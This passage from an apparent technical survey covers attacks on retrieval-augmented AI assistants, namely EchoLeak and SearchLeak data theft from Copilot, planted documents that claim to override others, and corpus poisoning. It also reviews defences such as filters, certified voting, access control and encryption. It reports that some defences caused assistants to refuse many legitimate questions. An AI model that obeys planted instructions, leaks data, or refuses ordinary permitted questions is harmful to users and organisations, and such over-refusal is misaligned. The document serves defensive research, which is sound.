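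Changes over time are also hard to interpret because refusal rates changed too. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that the share of false answers in NewsGuard's audits rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero as chatbots gained access to the live web. Among the questions that the chatbots answered, the share of falsehoods rose from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%. If the chatbots would have answered the refused questions falsely at the same 26% rate, about half of the overall increase came from answering more questions and the rest from answering less accurately. The rate did not change for every product. Euronews (2025) reports that Mistral's was 37% in both years.

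The choice of claims and products affects the results just as much. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) describes a NewsGuard test in August 2026 in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct ten pro-China claims 53% of the time. An older audit used stories from a Russian network of 167 fake local news sites. According to the counts BHRRC reproduces, 181 of 570 responses contained the false claim, 29 of them with a disclaimer. These rates can't be read as a trend because the claims differed each time.

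Auditors can't always tell whether a falsehood came from a retrieved page or from training. The stories NPR tested were less than eight months old, which makes retrieval the more likely source, and sometimes a citation identifies the source. According to NewsGuard, when Microsoft's Copilot was asked in Mandarin about a supposed mass petition against Taiwan's president, it cited a site from a network of 13 fake news sites. When NPR's testers asked about the same petition in English, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media.

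AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) covers a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, which found state-aligned sources in 57% of responses about global conflicts. An assistant may cite such a source to repeat its claim or to explain who is making it, and a count of citations does not distinguish between the two. NPR found that AI answers and ordinary search results linked to state-aligned sites at largely similar rates.

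The researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that chatbots give more false information when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This agrees with the benchmark result that adding correct texts to a document store weakens most poisoning attacks. It also explains how a false story about a hot-dog contest could fool assistants that recognised a much larger campaign about a bombed monastery, since reporters and fact-checkers had written about the monastery.

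### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could use it to steal internal data by sending a single email, even if the victim did not click on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft completed its fix in May and that Aim Labs published the finding, under the name EchoLeak, on 11 June.

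As in the earlier inbox example, Copilot retrieves the email while preparing an answer to another question. Willison (2025), who had seen similar flaws in a dozen products, lists three things that make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out.

The boundary between text from outside the company and data inside it failed. The sender had no right to read any of the files, but Copilot did, and the model received the sender's text and the company's data together. Microsoft had protections at this boundary, but *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded a classifier for injected instructions and then got around the removal of links. Testing each protection separately would not have revealed that one email could defeat both.

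Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed customers' data. There are no known victims, but outsiders have to rely largely on Microsoft's word because the service ran on its servers. The severity score reflects how bad an attack could have been, regardless of whether anyone exploited the flaw.

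A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to extract data from the same product. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of flaws that could give an attacker access to emails, meeting details, login codes and company files. The victim had to click once on a specially written link. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) explains that ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to stop the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address.

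SearchLeak did not need a poisoned document, because a link from a stranger could start a search with the victim's access rights. Limiting each employee to their own files would therefore have reduced the loss but not prevented it. According to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft repaired its servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published the details on 15 June. The reports describe a possible theft rather than an actual one. Microsoft called the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

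### ConfusedPilot and deleted files

Some leaks happen without an outsider or a hidden instruction. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested what Copilot does when a company deletes a file. They stored documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, deleted some of them, and repeated the same question until the answer changed. The table shows how long the deleted information continued to appear.

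| Removed information | In chat answers | In new documents written by Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| False text, edited out of a file | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
| False file, deleted | 42 seconds | Did not appear |
| Genuine text, edited out of a file | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Genuine file, deleted | 164 seconds | Did not appear |

This happens because Copilot searches an index that the software updates at intervals, rather than the files themselves. After an owner removes information from the files, the index still holds it until the next update, and the final check on the answer did not verify that its source still existed. The boundary that failed was the one between the file system and the index.

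The three-minute delay is short, and an attacker would have to know what to ask and when. The delay matters most after a mistake. If a manager shares a salary list with the whole company and withdraws it a minute later, an employee could still get its contents from Copilot, even if nobody had opened the file. If that employee saves the answer in their own document, the salaries will remain there after the manager deletes the original.

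RoyChowdhury and colleagues used the same set-up to test planted documents in a fictional clothing company. A saleswoman shares a false report of falling sales. When her director asks about sales, Copilot presents both her figures and the genuine ones, so he can see that something is wrong. After she adds a line claiming that her report overrides all others, Copilot gives only the false figures. If she instead adds a line falsely marking the report as confidential, Copilot refuses to discuss the subject. In trials with 100 to 500 related documents, the override line took effect after one to seven minutes and the confidentiality line after five to twelve. The team did not measure how often each attack worked.

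This was a controlled test with no real victims. The team proposed checking retrieved documents for malicious text and tracking who may see each piece of information, but did not report a fix by Microsoft. Updating the index immediately would close the gap but slow down answers and require more computing.

The security company Knostic found a closely related flaw in Copilot, which could still reveal a file's contents to a user for a while after the owner withdrew that user's access, probably because the permission change reached Copilot late. Microsoft has since fixed this. Access control, which a later section covers, protects a document only if each permission change reaches the index before the next question arrives.

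## Trials of defences against planted false documents

An operator can try to stop a planted falsehood when the document enters the store, after the retriever returns it, or while the generator writes its answer. If these defences fail, the operator can trace the bad answer to the text that caused it and delete that text. Several defences have cut attack success rates to a few per cent in their designers' own tests, but few of those tests included an adaptive attacker.

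### What each defence looks for

Operators can screen documents on entry, before anyone asks a question. They can check a document's source, for example by admitting only files on an approved list, or check its text for wording that known attacks tend to contain.

A filter that acts after retrieval can also use the question. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measure how densely a text repeats the words of the question and its likely answer. An attacker needs those words to rank well and to lead the model to the false answer, whereas a genuine article usually covers more ground. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model draft an answer from each retrieved text alone, then calculates:

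word density = uses in the text of words that match the question or draft answer ÷ number of different words in the text

Words with similar meanings count as matches. Suppose a planted text has 40 different words and uses matching words 12 times. Its density is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.30, so a filter with a threshold of 0.2 removes it. A genuine page with 120 different words and the same 12 matches has a density of 0.10, so the filter keeps it.

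With GPT-4 as the generator, FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 87% to 3%. The system answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 83% with an unpoisoned store. The table shows how the results on MS MARCO depend on the threshold.

| Threshold | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 46% |
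| 0.5 | 54% | 28% |

An operator with no sample of the attack would have to guess where to set the threshold, since a strict one also removes genuine texts and a loose one lets planted texts through. A short help page that repeats a customer's question and answers it in one line would probably score high too, although shops should publish such pages.

The test conditions favoured the filter. Each question came with two planted and two genuine texts, and the generator received two of the four, so removing both planted texts still left enough genuine ones. In the original PoisonedRAG experiment, planted texts made up about 90% or more of the five texts retrieved, and a perfect filter would often have left the generator with no texts at all. Edemacu and colleagues tested no other attack and no adaptive attacker. New filters of this type keep appearing, such as *GuardRAG* (2026), which needs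 no training and no extra calls to the generator.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the defence that did best against attacks in RAG Security Bench. When an attacker generates several texts for the same question and false answer, the texts' vectors usually lie close together. The defence therefore splits the retrieved texts into two groups by their vectors and removes a group whose members also share much of their wording. The generator then checks the remaining texts against its own knowledge.

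Grouping can't do much about a single planted text, which has nothing to form a group with. In tests of PoisonedRAG with one text per question and Mistral Nemo as the generator, this first step alone lowered the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 68% to 54% and left it almost unchanged on MS MARCO. Adding the second step, which uses the model's own knowledge, brought the rates down to 13% and 12%. Most of the reduction therefore came from that knowledge. Without any documents, the model could answer 57% of the HotpotQA questions and 70% of the MS MARCO ones, but it would not know something like a shop's return period.

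Attackers can also work around defences that look for clusters and conflicts. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose largest gains over earlier attacks came against these defences.

### Three layers and an attacker who knows about them

If each check has a weakness, a defence can combine several so that a planted text has to get past all of them. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *TriShieldRAG* and, unusually, published a detailed account of how it failed.

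The first layer screens documents on entry. It scores each one for repetition and for wording typical of the standard attack, and blocks any that scores 0.5 or more. The second layer gives each retrieved text a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The source score is 1 for an approved origin, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for a distrusted one. The consistency score measures how many of the text's words also occur in the other retrieved texts. The relevance score comes from the retriever and has the lowest weight because attackers write their texts to raise it. The layer drops any text with a combined score below 0.35.

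The third layer gives the remaining texts to three models from different developers: Claude, Mistral Small and a small version of Llama 3.2. It accepts an answer if at least two models agree. Otherwise, it removes the least trusted third of the texts and asks all three models again, so one question can take six model calls.

The team used the false passages that Zou and colleagues had released, five for each question, and tested 100 questions from each of two sets. The adaptive attacker changed only the formatting of the documents, not the false passages themselves, and needed no access to the retriever.

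| Attack success | Natural Questions, standard attack | Natural Questions, adaptive attack | HotpotQA, standard attack | HotpotQA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
| All three layers | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

On Natural Questions, the first layer blocked the standard attack on 99 of the 100 questions, so the other two layers had almost no attacks left to block. That layer relied on one surface feature of the documents, which gave every planted text a score of exactly 0.5. Once the format changed, it missed all 500 planted documents.

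The new format lowered the attacker's success rate on the undefended system from 79% to 56%, so an attacker would use the standard version there. The three layers helped by forcing a switch to the new format, which reduced the attacker's best result on Natural Questions from 79% to 62%. The first layer alone would have forced the same switch and left the attacker with about 56%. The other two layers made the outcome slightly worse and added most of the computation.

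That six-point difference may partly come from the choice of models. The undefended system used one model and the defended one used three, and on several questions the two smaller models outvoted Claude when it was right. On HotpotQA, the one-point difference is within the noise. The full system gave no measurable protection against this attacker on either set.

The attacker was also weak, so 62% is not the worst case. Mohanty and colleagues cite similar cases elsewhere in machine-learning security, including a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting manipulated inputs by designing attacks against each one.

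### Why the layers failed together

The second and third layers both judge the retrieved texts as a group, so once enough of those texts are false, their consistency counts in favour of the false claim.

Mohanty and colleagues had expected planted texts to start scoring higher for consistency than genuine ones when more than half of the retrieved texts were planted. The share they measured was 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. With five retrieved texts, the consistency score therefore fails at the second planted text on the first two datasets and at the third on MS MARCO.

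Planted texts probably gain this advantage because they all support one claim and reuse the same words, while genuine passages on a subject vary more. This explanation is incomplete, because a formula the team derived from it predicted a share below 21% for MS MARCO, and they found 56%. Without a better formula, each operator would have to measure the limit on their own store.

In a further test, the researchers bypassed the first layer and chose how many of the five texts were false. The table shows the results on 100 Natural Questions items.

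| Planted texts out of five | Attack success | Agreement between the models | Questions on which the retry discarded a genuine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 94% | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 92% | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 84% | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 0 |

Planting one of the five texts is just below the 21% limit, but the attack still succeeded 13% of the time, so staying under the limit does not make a system safe. Agreement between the models fell while the texts contradicted each other, then was highest when all five were false and almost every answer was wrong. The models came from three companies but read the same five texts, so their agreement shows that the texts are consistent with each other, as they are when all five are poisoned.

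The effect of a majority vote among models depends on how often each model gives the attacker's answer and whether the models fail on the same questions. If three models make errors independently and each gives the attacker's answer 30% of the time, at least two of them do so 22% of the time. If each does so 60% of the time, at least two do so 65% of the time, so the vote makes things worse. If the models all fail on the same questions, the vote changes nothing.

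Mohanty and colleagues also blame the retry. They say the genuine text has the lowest trust score by that stage, so the software discards it and the models vote again on the remaining texts. Their own counts don't support this as the main cause. The retry discarded genuine texts most often when there was no attack, because the models had phrased the same fact differently, and never when three or more texts were false.

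The second layer failed even though the researchers had labelled every planted document as distrusted, which is help that a real operator would lack. The labels gave ordinary documents from unknown sources an advantage of 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.18 over planted ones in the trust score. In one respect the trial was harder than it should have been, because the team had never set up one of the first layer's three detectors.

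Mohanty and colleagues now think RobustRAG's approach is sounder because a false text can't affect how the model reads the others. The next section covers the mathematical guarantee that this design allows.

### Prevented and introduced failures

Dahal and Xiong measure how often a defence causes failures of its own by comparing the answers that defended and undefended systems give to poisoned questions. They count a failure as prevented if only the undefended system gives the attacker's answer, and as introduced if only the defended system does.

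net reduction = prevented − introduced

One trial used a HotpotQA store containing one poisoned text for each of 100 questions, with Llama 3 8B as the generator. Without a defence, 60 answers contained the attacker's target. TrustRAG prevented 20 of these but introduced 20 others, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented cases would make it look as if TrustRAG had stopped a third of the successful attacks.

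These counts come from string matching, so they include answers that mention the false claim but reject it. When a model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the count was 35 without a defence and 11 with TrustRAG.

Dahal and Xiong then read the 40 pairs of answers in which the string-match result had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 failures that TrustRAG appeared to have prevented, but only six of the 20 it appeared to have introduced. In the other 14, the defended system had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore reduced harm in this test, though it also caused a few failures.

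On Natural Questions with one poisoned text, TrustRAG did slightly worse than an adapted version of RobustRAG when scored by string matching, with 46 target answers against 42. It did much better by the judge's count of endorsed falsehoods, with 7 against 20.

A prompt that told the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsed falsehoods from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. InstructRAG also works through the prompt, but it lowered attack success rates in RAG Security Bench. Operators therefore can't assume that a sensible-sounding warning will help until they have tested its exact wording.

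The number of planted texts matters just as much for detectors. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that measure the spread of the retriever's scores and make the system decline to answer if the spread is unusual. On HotpotQA, each caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the target when there was one planted text, but none of 96 when there were five. On Natural Questions, they caught about half the cases with one planted text and only 1 of 92 with five. A single planted text probably stands out because it scores far above the genuine ones, whereas five high-scoring texts leave no gap.

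TrustRAG's grouping step has the opposite weakness, since it needs several similar texts. Using both kinds of detector looks more promising than stacking layers that fail under the same conditions, but these studies did not test the two together.

A filter that removes most of the planted texts may not stop the attack. In all 96 successful HotpotQA attacks with five planted texts, at least one of the texts could produce the target answer on its own.

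These results come from adapted versions of the defences and mostly from one generator of modest size. The judge was unsure about roughly a tenth of the HotpotQA answers in the one-text test, and it gave no verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean questions were correct. The study therefore can't establish how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy.

### Layers in an assistant for building rules

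*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, November 2026), a master's thesis, measures that drawback more directly. It tests an assistant that answers questions about British building regulations, where a wrong stair width or barrier height could endanger people. The assistant uses LightRAG, software that retrieves passages and also builds a network of the things the documents mention, with a short description of each.

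One study tested three layers of defence in every combination. The retrieval layer admits passages only from documents on an approved list. The graph layer compares relations in the network with a table of official values. The generation layer uses a second model to check whether the cited passages support each sentence, and withholds the answer if it can't confirm that support. The table shows five of the eight combinations, with 72 questions that the attacker targeted and 78 that the attacker did not.

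| Layers in use | Attack success | Refused, targeted questions | Correct, targeted questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Retrieval and generation | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The last combination had the lowest attack success rate, but it refused about three-quarters of the targeted questions and answered fewer than half as many correctly as the system with no defence. The generation layer withheld both true and false answers because it could not confirm them. It never identified a contradiction.

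The benefits of the layers did not add up. Among the targeted questions, the retrieval layer alone raised correct answers by 43.5 percentage points, and the generation layer alone lowered them by 37.5. If the effects were independent, using both would give:

42.1% + 43.5 − 37.5 = 48.1%

The actual figure was 19.4%. After the retrieval layer had removed the planted passages, the generator could have answered most questions correctly, but the generation layer withheld many of those answers. Adding the retrieval layer to the other two gained only 9.7 points. Nobody could have predicted these results from separate tests of each layer.

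The retrieval layer did not check whether documents were true, so it would reject a genuine new amendment as readily as a forged one if neither was on the list. In a test of this with a real 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it, the assistant answered 17 correctly with the amendment off the list and 16 with it on the list.

The retrieval layer appeared to have no drawback because the amendment's content reached the generator through the descriptions in the network, which no layer checked. Planted claims could reach the generator the same way. In every attack that succeeded despite the retrieval layer, the answer cited no planted passage. The software therefore has to apply an approved list before it builds its index, not only when it retrieves passages.

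An attacker who adapted to the defence layers gained nothing in this study, but the retrieval layer had removed every planted passage from the prompt, so the test could hardly have shown a difference. In a repeat of the test with only the generation layer, adapting again brought no clear gain.

The thesis also shows a scoring error opposite to the one Dahal and Xiong found. The trial used three forged amendment notices, and all 18 answers repeated the forged value as the current rule. The automatic scoring marked many of these answers correct because they also gave the genuine value, though they described it as superseded. A builder who read that an 800 mm stair width had changed to 900 mm would follow the false 900 mm figure.

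### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Traceback starts after a user or a monitoring system has flagged an answer, so it can't protect the first person who reads the falsehood, but it can limit how many others do. In the earlier example, a planted text misled about 450 of the 1,000 employees who asked a question. If the operator had removed the text after the first 20 had asked, it would have misled about nine of them.

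The available methods use different signals to identify planted texts. RAGForensics has a language model label the retrieved texts as poisoned or harmless, removes those labelled poisoned, and searches again until the results look clean. RAGOrigin scores each text by its similarity to the question, its relation to the bad answer, and how strongly it leads another model to produce that answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) measures the influence of individual tokens.

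*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method meant to find the exact phrase responsible for a false answer, so that an operator can repair a long document instead of deleting it. The software records the prompt behind each answer. Suppose an assistant names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The software hides one retrieved text at a time and runs the model again. If hiding a text removes "Sydney" from the answer, the software repeats the test on that text's sentences, then on phrases within them. It tests at most five texts, five sentences and twelve phrases per round, which limits the number of model runs.

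Cui and Liu scored the method by comparing the characters it marked with those the attacker had planted, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The average score over six models ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, adapted to mark phrases and tested on four of the models, scored between 0.36 and 0.82 on Natural Questions.

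These scores cover only answers that matched a planted claim. One of the six models, GPT-5 mini, declined to answer 88% to 97% of the time under attack, which left the method few answers to trace. It resisted the falsehoods, but an attacker who wanted to block answers would have succeeded. Mohanty and colleagues add that deleting the source may not end the problem if the system has saved the bad answer for reuse.

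### What a report on a defence should contain

A useful report gives results for the same questions with and without poisoning, and in each case with and without the defence. Dahal and Xiong recommend this because it shows both the failures the defence prevents and those it introduces. The report should count answers that endorse a falsehood separately from answers that only mention it, and state how many answers the judge could not classify. The trial should also vary the number of planted texts, since a result with one text may not hold with five.

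If a defence has several layers, readers need results for each combination of layers. Trials also need enough questions to give stable results. In a ten-question pilot by Mohanty and colleagues, repeated runs on identical inputs gave success rates from 40% to 70%. With 100 questions, the rates varied by only a few percentage points.

A trial should test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works, and show that the adapted attack gets past the part it targets. Mohanty and colleagues' software cancelled a run unless every adapted document had evaded the first layer. Without such a check, a low success rate might only mean that the researchers had designed a poor attack.

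Trials should report refusals and accuracy on clean questions alongside the attack success rate, because most questions on most systems have nothing to do with an attack. Suppose the building-rules assistant receives 100,000 questions, of which an attacker has targeted 100. At the rates in He's trial, the undefended system would give the attacker's answer about 16 times. The retrieval and generation layers together would prevent all 16, but the system would lose more than 57,000 correct answers on the other questions. The retrieval layer alone would let about two false answers through, with no measurable loss on the other questions.

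## Mathematical guarantees and protections built into the design

A mathematical guarantee covers every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but no others. Trials only measure how a defence performs against the attacks tested. For example, TriShieldRAG stopped nearly all standard attacks on Natural Questions, but it stopped fewer once its designers reformatted the planted documents, a change that a proof would have had to cover along with every other possible format.

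### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, one of the defences in RAG Security Bench, has a proof of robustness against planted falsehoods. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had the generator answer the question from each retrieved passage alone, then combined the answers. A poisoned passage can therefore change the answer based on it, but not the answers based on other passages.

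The simplest way to combine short answers is to count them as votes. Suppose a passages support the leading answer and b support the runner-up. An attacker who can change m passages does the most damage by turning m votes for the leader into votes for the runner-up:

new lead = (a − m) − (b + m) = (a − b) − 2m

The leading answer therefore survives whenever its original lead, a − b, is greater than 2m. Suppose four of a shop's five retrieved passages give a return period of 30 days and one gives 14, so the lead is 3. If an attacker changes one passage, 30 days keeps at least a 3–2 majority whatever the attacker writes, but changing two can give 14 days a 3–2 majority.

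The rule offers little protection for facts that few documents mention. For most questions in the CorruptRAG study, fewer than three of the five retrieved texts supported the correct answer. If two passages support it and the other three give no answer, the lead is 2, and changing one supporting passage can produce a tie. Xiang's team considers this limit unavoidable because once malicious passages outnumber useful ones, even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone.

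### What the published certificate covers

Unlike this simple rule, the published proof mainly concerns an attacker who adds passages without altering existing ones. If the retriever returns k passages, m added ones push out the m lowest-ranked genuine passages and leave the other k − m unchanged. With voting, the leading answer is safe if its lead among those k − m passages is greater than m.

This rule is sometimes more favourable because the attacker can't choose which genuine passages to remove. In the shop example, suppose the attacker adds two passages, which displace the two lowest-ranked genuine ones. If the passage giving 14 days is displaced, the three genuine passages that remain all give 30 days and win 3–2. If it ranked higher, the remaining genuine passages split 2–1 and the attacker wins.

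The proof also has to cover free text, since "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and runs the generator again with only those keywords and the question. Each keyword counts once per answer, so m poisoned passages can raise its count by at most m.

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages, one of them planted, and a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept. A keyword that appears in at least three of the answers from the nine genuine passages is always kept, and one that appears in fewer than two never is. The attacker can control only whether keywords that appear in exactly two are kept. To certify a question, the software generates an answer for every combination of these undecided keywords and takes the lowest quality score.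 Fifteen undecided keywords give 32,768 combinations, and a question with more than fifteen is treated as having no guarantee.

For longer answers, a second version combines the passages one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token given each passage. A probability can't exceed 1, so a single passage has limited influence on the total. If the two highest totals are too close, this version uses the token the model would choose without any documents.

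On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly and had no certified accuracy. In the main tests, the attacker could poison one passage in ten. The proof leaves open whether an attacker could change the third of the answers that make up the gap between 71% and 38%. Against PoisonedRAG and planted commands, RobustRAG cut attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

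*RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a newer certified defence, says RobustRAG is proven to always return accurate responses. This overstates the result, because the proof applies only to questions that pass the certification. The certification also requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, which researchers have for a test set but an operator doesn't have for a new question. Xiang's team used Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, so the percentages could be quite different with current models.

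The proof also doesn't cover attacks with more planted passages than it allows for. In RAG Security Bench, where planted texts made up most of the retrieved passages, several attacks got past RobustRAG. These results don't contradict the proof, but they show why an operator needs to limit how many documents one person can add.

### When the answer needs several passages

Answering from each passage separately works poorly when no single passage is enough to answer the question. Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. One passage names the director, and another gives that person's birthplace. A model given only one of these passages should reply that it can't answer, so there are no correct answers to combine.

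RobustRAG can put neighbouring passages into groups, but this weakens the guarantee. Ten passages in pairs give only five answers to combine, so one poisoned passage can spoil a fifth of them instead of a tenth. If a question needs two passages, both must also be in the same pair. Putting all ten in one group solves that problem but produces an ordinary RAG system, whose answer one poisoned passage can spoil.

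Reading passages separately also requires more computation. With ten ungrouped passages, RobustRAG's keyword version runs the generator 11 times per question, although the first ten runs can happen in parallel.

### Limiting what one document can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect a system's output. The system answers partly at random, so that adding or removing a document changes the probability of any answer only slightly. For example, the software could answer from each passage separately and add random noise to the vote counts before choosing a winner. The formal condition is:

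Pr[M(q, D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(q, D′) in S] + δ

Here M is the whole system, q is the question, and D and D′ are any two document stores that differ by one document. S is any set of possible answers. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no answer can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with a particular patient's letter in the store as without it. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the letter is there can become at most 73% sure after one answer, no matter how they word the question.

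The same formula limits accuracy. Suppose only one document gives a shop's return period for sale items, and the assistant guesses the period correctly 5% of the time without it. With the document, the assistant can be correct at most 2.7 × 5%, or about 14%, of the time. Raising ε to 3 increases the factor to about 20 and removes this limit, but the attacker can then become 95% sure that the letter is in the store.

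Differential privacy is therefore poorly suited to questions about a single private record. It suits facts that many documents share, such as side effects that a clinic's patients often report. If three documents give the return period, the limit at ε = 1 rises to e³ × 5%, or about 100%, so it no longer restricts accuracy. But protection also weakens in the same way for a patient who is the subject of three letters.

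Repeated questions also weaken the guarantee. Under the simplest accounting rule, the ε values add up, so 200 questions at 0.1 each give a total of 20. The factor e^20 is about 485 million, which is too large to give any practical protection. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the operator still has to limit the number of questions.

Adding noise does not by itself provide a strong guarantee, and one noise-based defence did little against the membership inference attack described earlier. Bodea and colleagues found that few papers on leakage state exactly which kind of leakage they aim to prevent, and many proposed protections are not yet mature.

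### Checking permission before searching

Access control prevents leaks by keeping documents from users who have no right to read them. In the notation used earlier, with u for the user, the search becomes:

R(q, D, u) = Top-k { sim(E(q), E(d)) : d in D and u may read d }

The system has to check permissions before it ranks passages. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, a practitioner's article on the security of vector databases, warns that searching a shared index and then deleting other customers' results can break the separation between customers. It can also make answers worse. If four of the top five passages belong to other customers, deleting them leaves only one, even if the user's documents contain other useful passages.

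This sets retrieval coverage to zero for documents the user isn't allowed to read. A command to copy the prompt can't reveal a passage that the prompt doesn't contain, however well the model follows instructions. However, the protection depends on the permissions being correct, and the delays in updating Copilot's index show that they can be out of date.

Access control does not protect an assistant whose users all have the same rights. If a shop puts internal memos in its public assistant's document database and marks them readable by everyone, any customer can try to extract them.

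A permission check also can't stop planted text from steering an authorised user's assistant. The EchoLeak email was in the victim's own inbox, and the victim was entitled to read both the email and the company's files, so the check would have allowed both into the same prompt.

### Encrypting the store

Encryption protects documents from someone who obtains a copy of the database. The vectors need protection too, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct much of a passage from its vector. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes SAG, a system that encrypts both text and vectors before storing them. When a user asks a question, the software checks the user's identity and master key, decrypts that user's private passages, adds the public ones, and runs an ordinary search.

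The proof of confidentiality uses a standard test in which an attacker chooses two texts, receives an encrypted version of one, and has to guess which was encrypted. The proof shows that anyone who could guess noticeably better than chance could also break the underlying encryption method, which is based on the widely used AES cipher.

SAG assumes that the attacker sees only stored data and that secure hardware protects the keys and the running computation. Its encryption therefore protects data on a stolen disk, but doesn't stop a customer from extracting data with a cleverly worded question. An identity check, which is a form of access control, keeps customers from reading each other's documents. Once an authorised user's passages are in the prompt, encryption no longer limits what the answer can reveal.

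SAG also tries to prevent poisoning by attaching to each public passage a code calculated with the administrator's secret key. If someone alters the passage, the code no longer matches and the software restores the earlier version. But the code only verifies that the text hasn't changed since the administrator approved it, so a false document that the administrator approved would also have a valid code.

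One version of SAG stores the key to each passage inside the previous one. A thief who obtains one key can read the passages after it but not those before it. The software has to decrypt the user's whole private collection in sequence before it can search, which could be slow for a large collection. The other version encrypts the passages independently and is faster.

### Keeping retrieved text away from the answering model

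RobustRAG still gives retrieved text to the generator, one passage at a time. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, argue that the model that writes the final answer should never read this text at all. Their system divides the work into four steps:

- An extractor, the only component that reads the documents, turns them into short claims. For example, a sentence about research showing that the herb coltsfoot helps people sleep becomes "coltsfoot, supports, sleep".
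- An auditor compares the claims from different documents and rejects risky ones.
- A gate decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient, insufficient or contradictory.
- A final model writes the answer using only the approved claims.

The auditor calculates risk as:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and support is the share of other documents' claims on the same subject that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim with a risk above 0.65. Suppose a false claim has an influence of 0.9. With no support, its risk is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. If the attacker raises its support to 0.5 by planting more documents, the risk falls to 0.45 and the claim passes.

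The table compares attack success rates on 50 questions from each dataset. The last column shows how many questions Cordon-MAS answered when there was no attack.

| Dataset | No defence | RobustRAG | Cordon-MAS | Clean questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 62.0% | 44.0% | 2.0% | 74% |
| FiQA | 18.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 58% |
| Natural Questions | 8.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 50% |
| MS MARCO | 20.9% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 79% |
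| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 40% |
| Average | 27.5% | 14.3% | 2.1% | 60% |

Cordon-MAS refused 40% of clean questions, but many of those answers would have been wrong anyway. It answered about 49% of all clean questions correctly, compared with about 53% for the undefended system. It did worst on HotpotQA, because its extractor reads each document separately and can't connect facts from two of them. It also took 2.2 times as long per question as the undefended system and cost 2.8 times as much.

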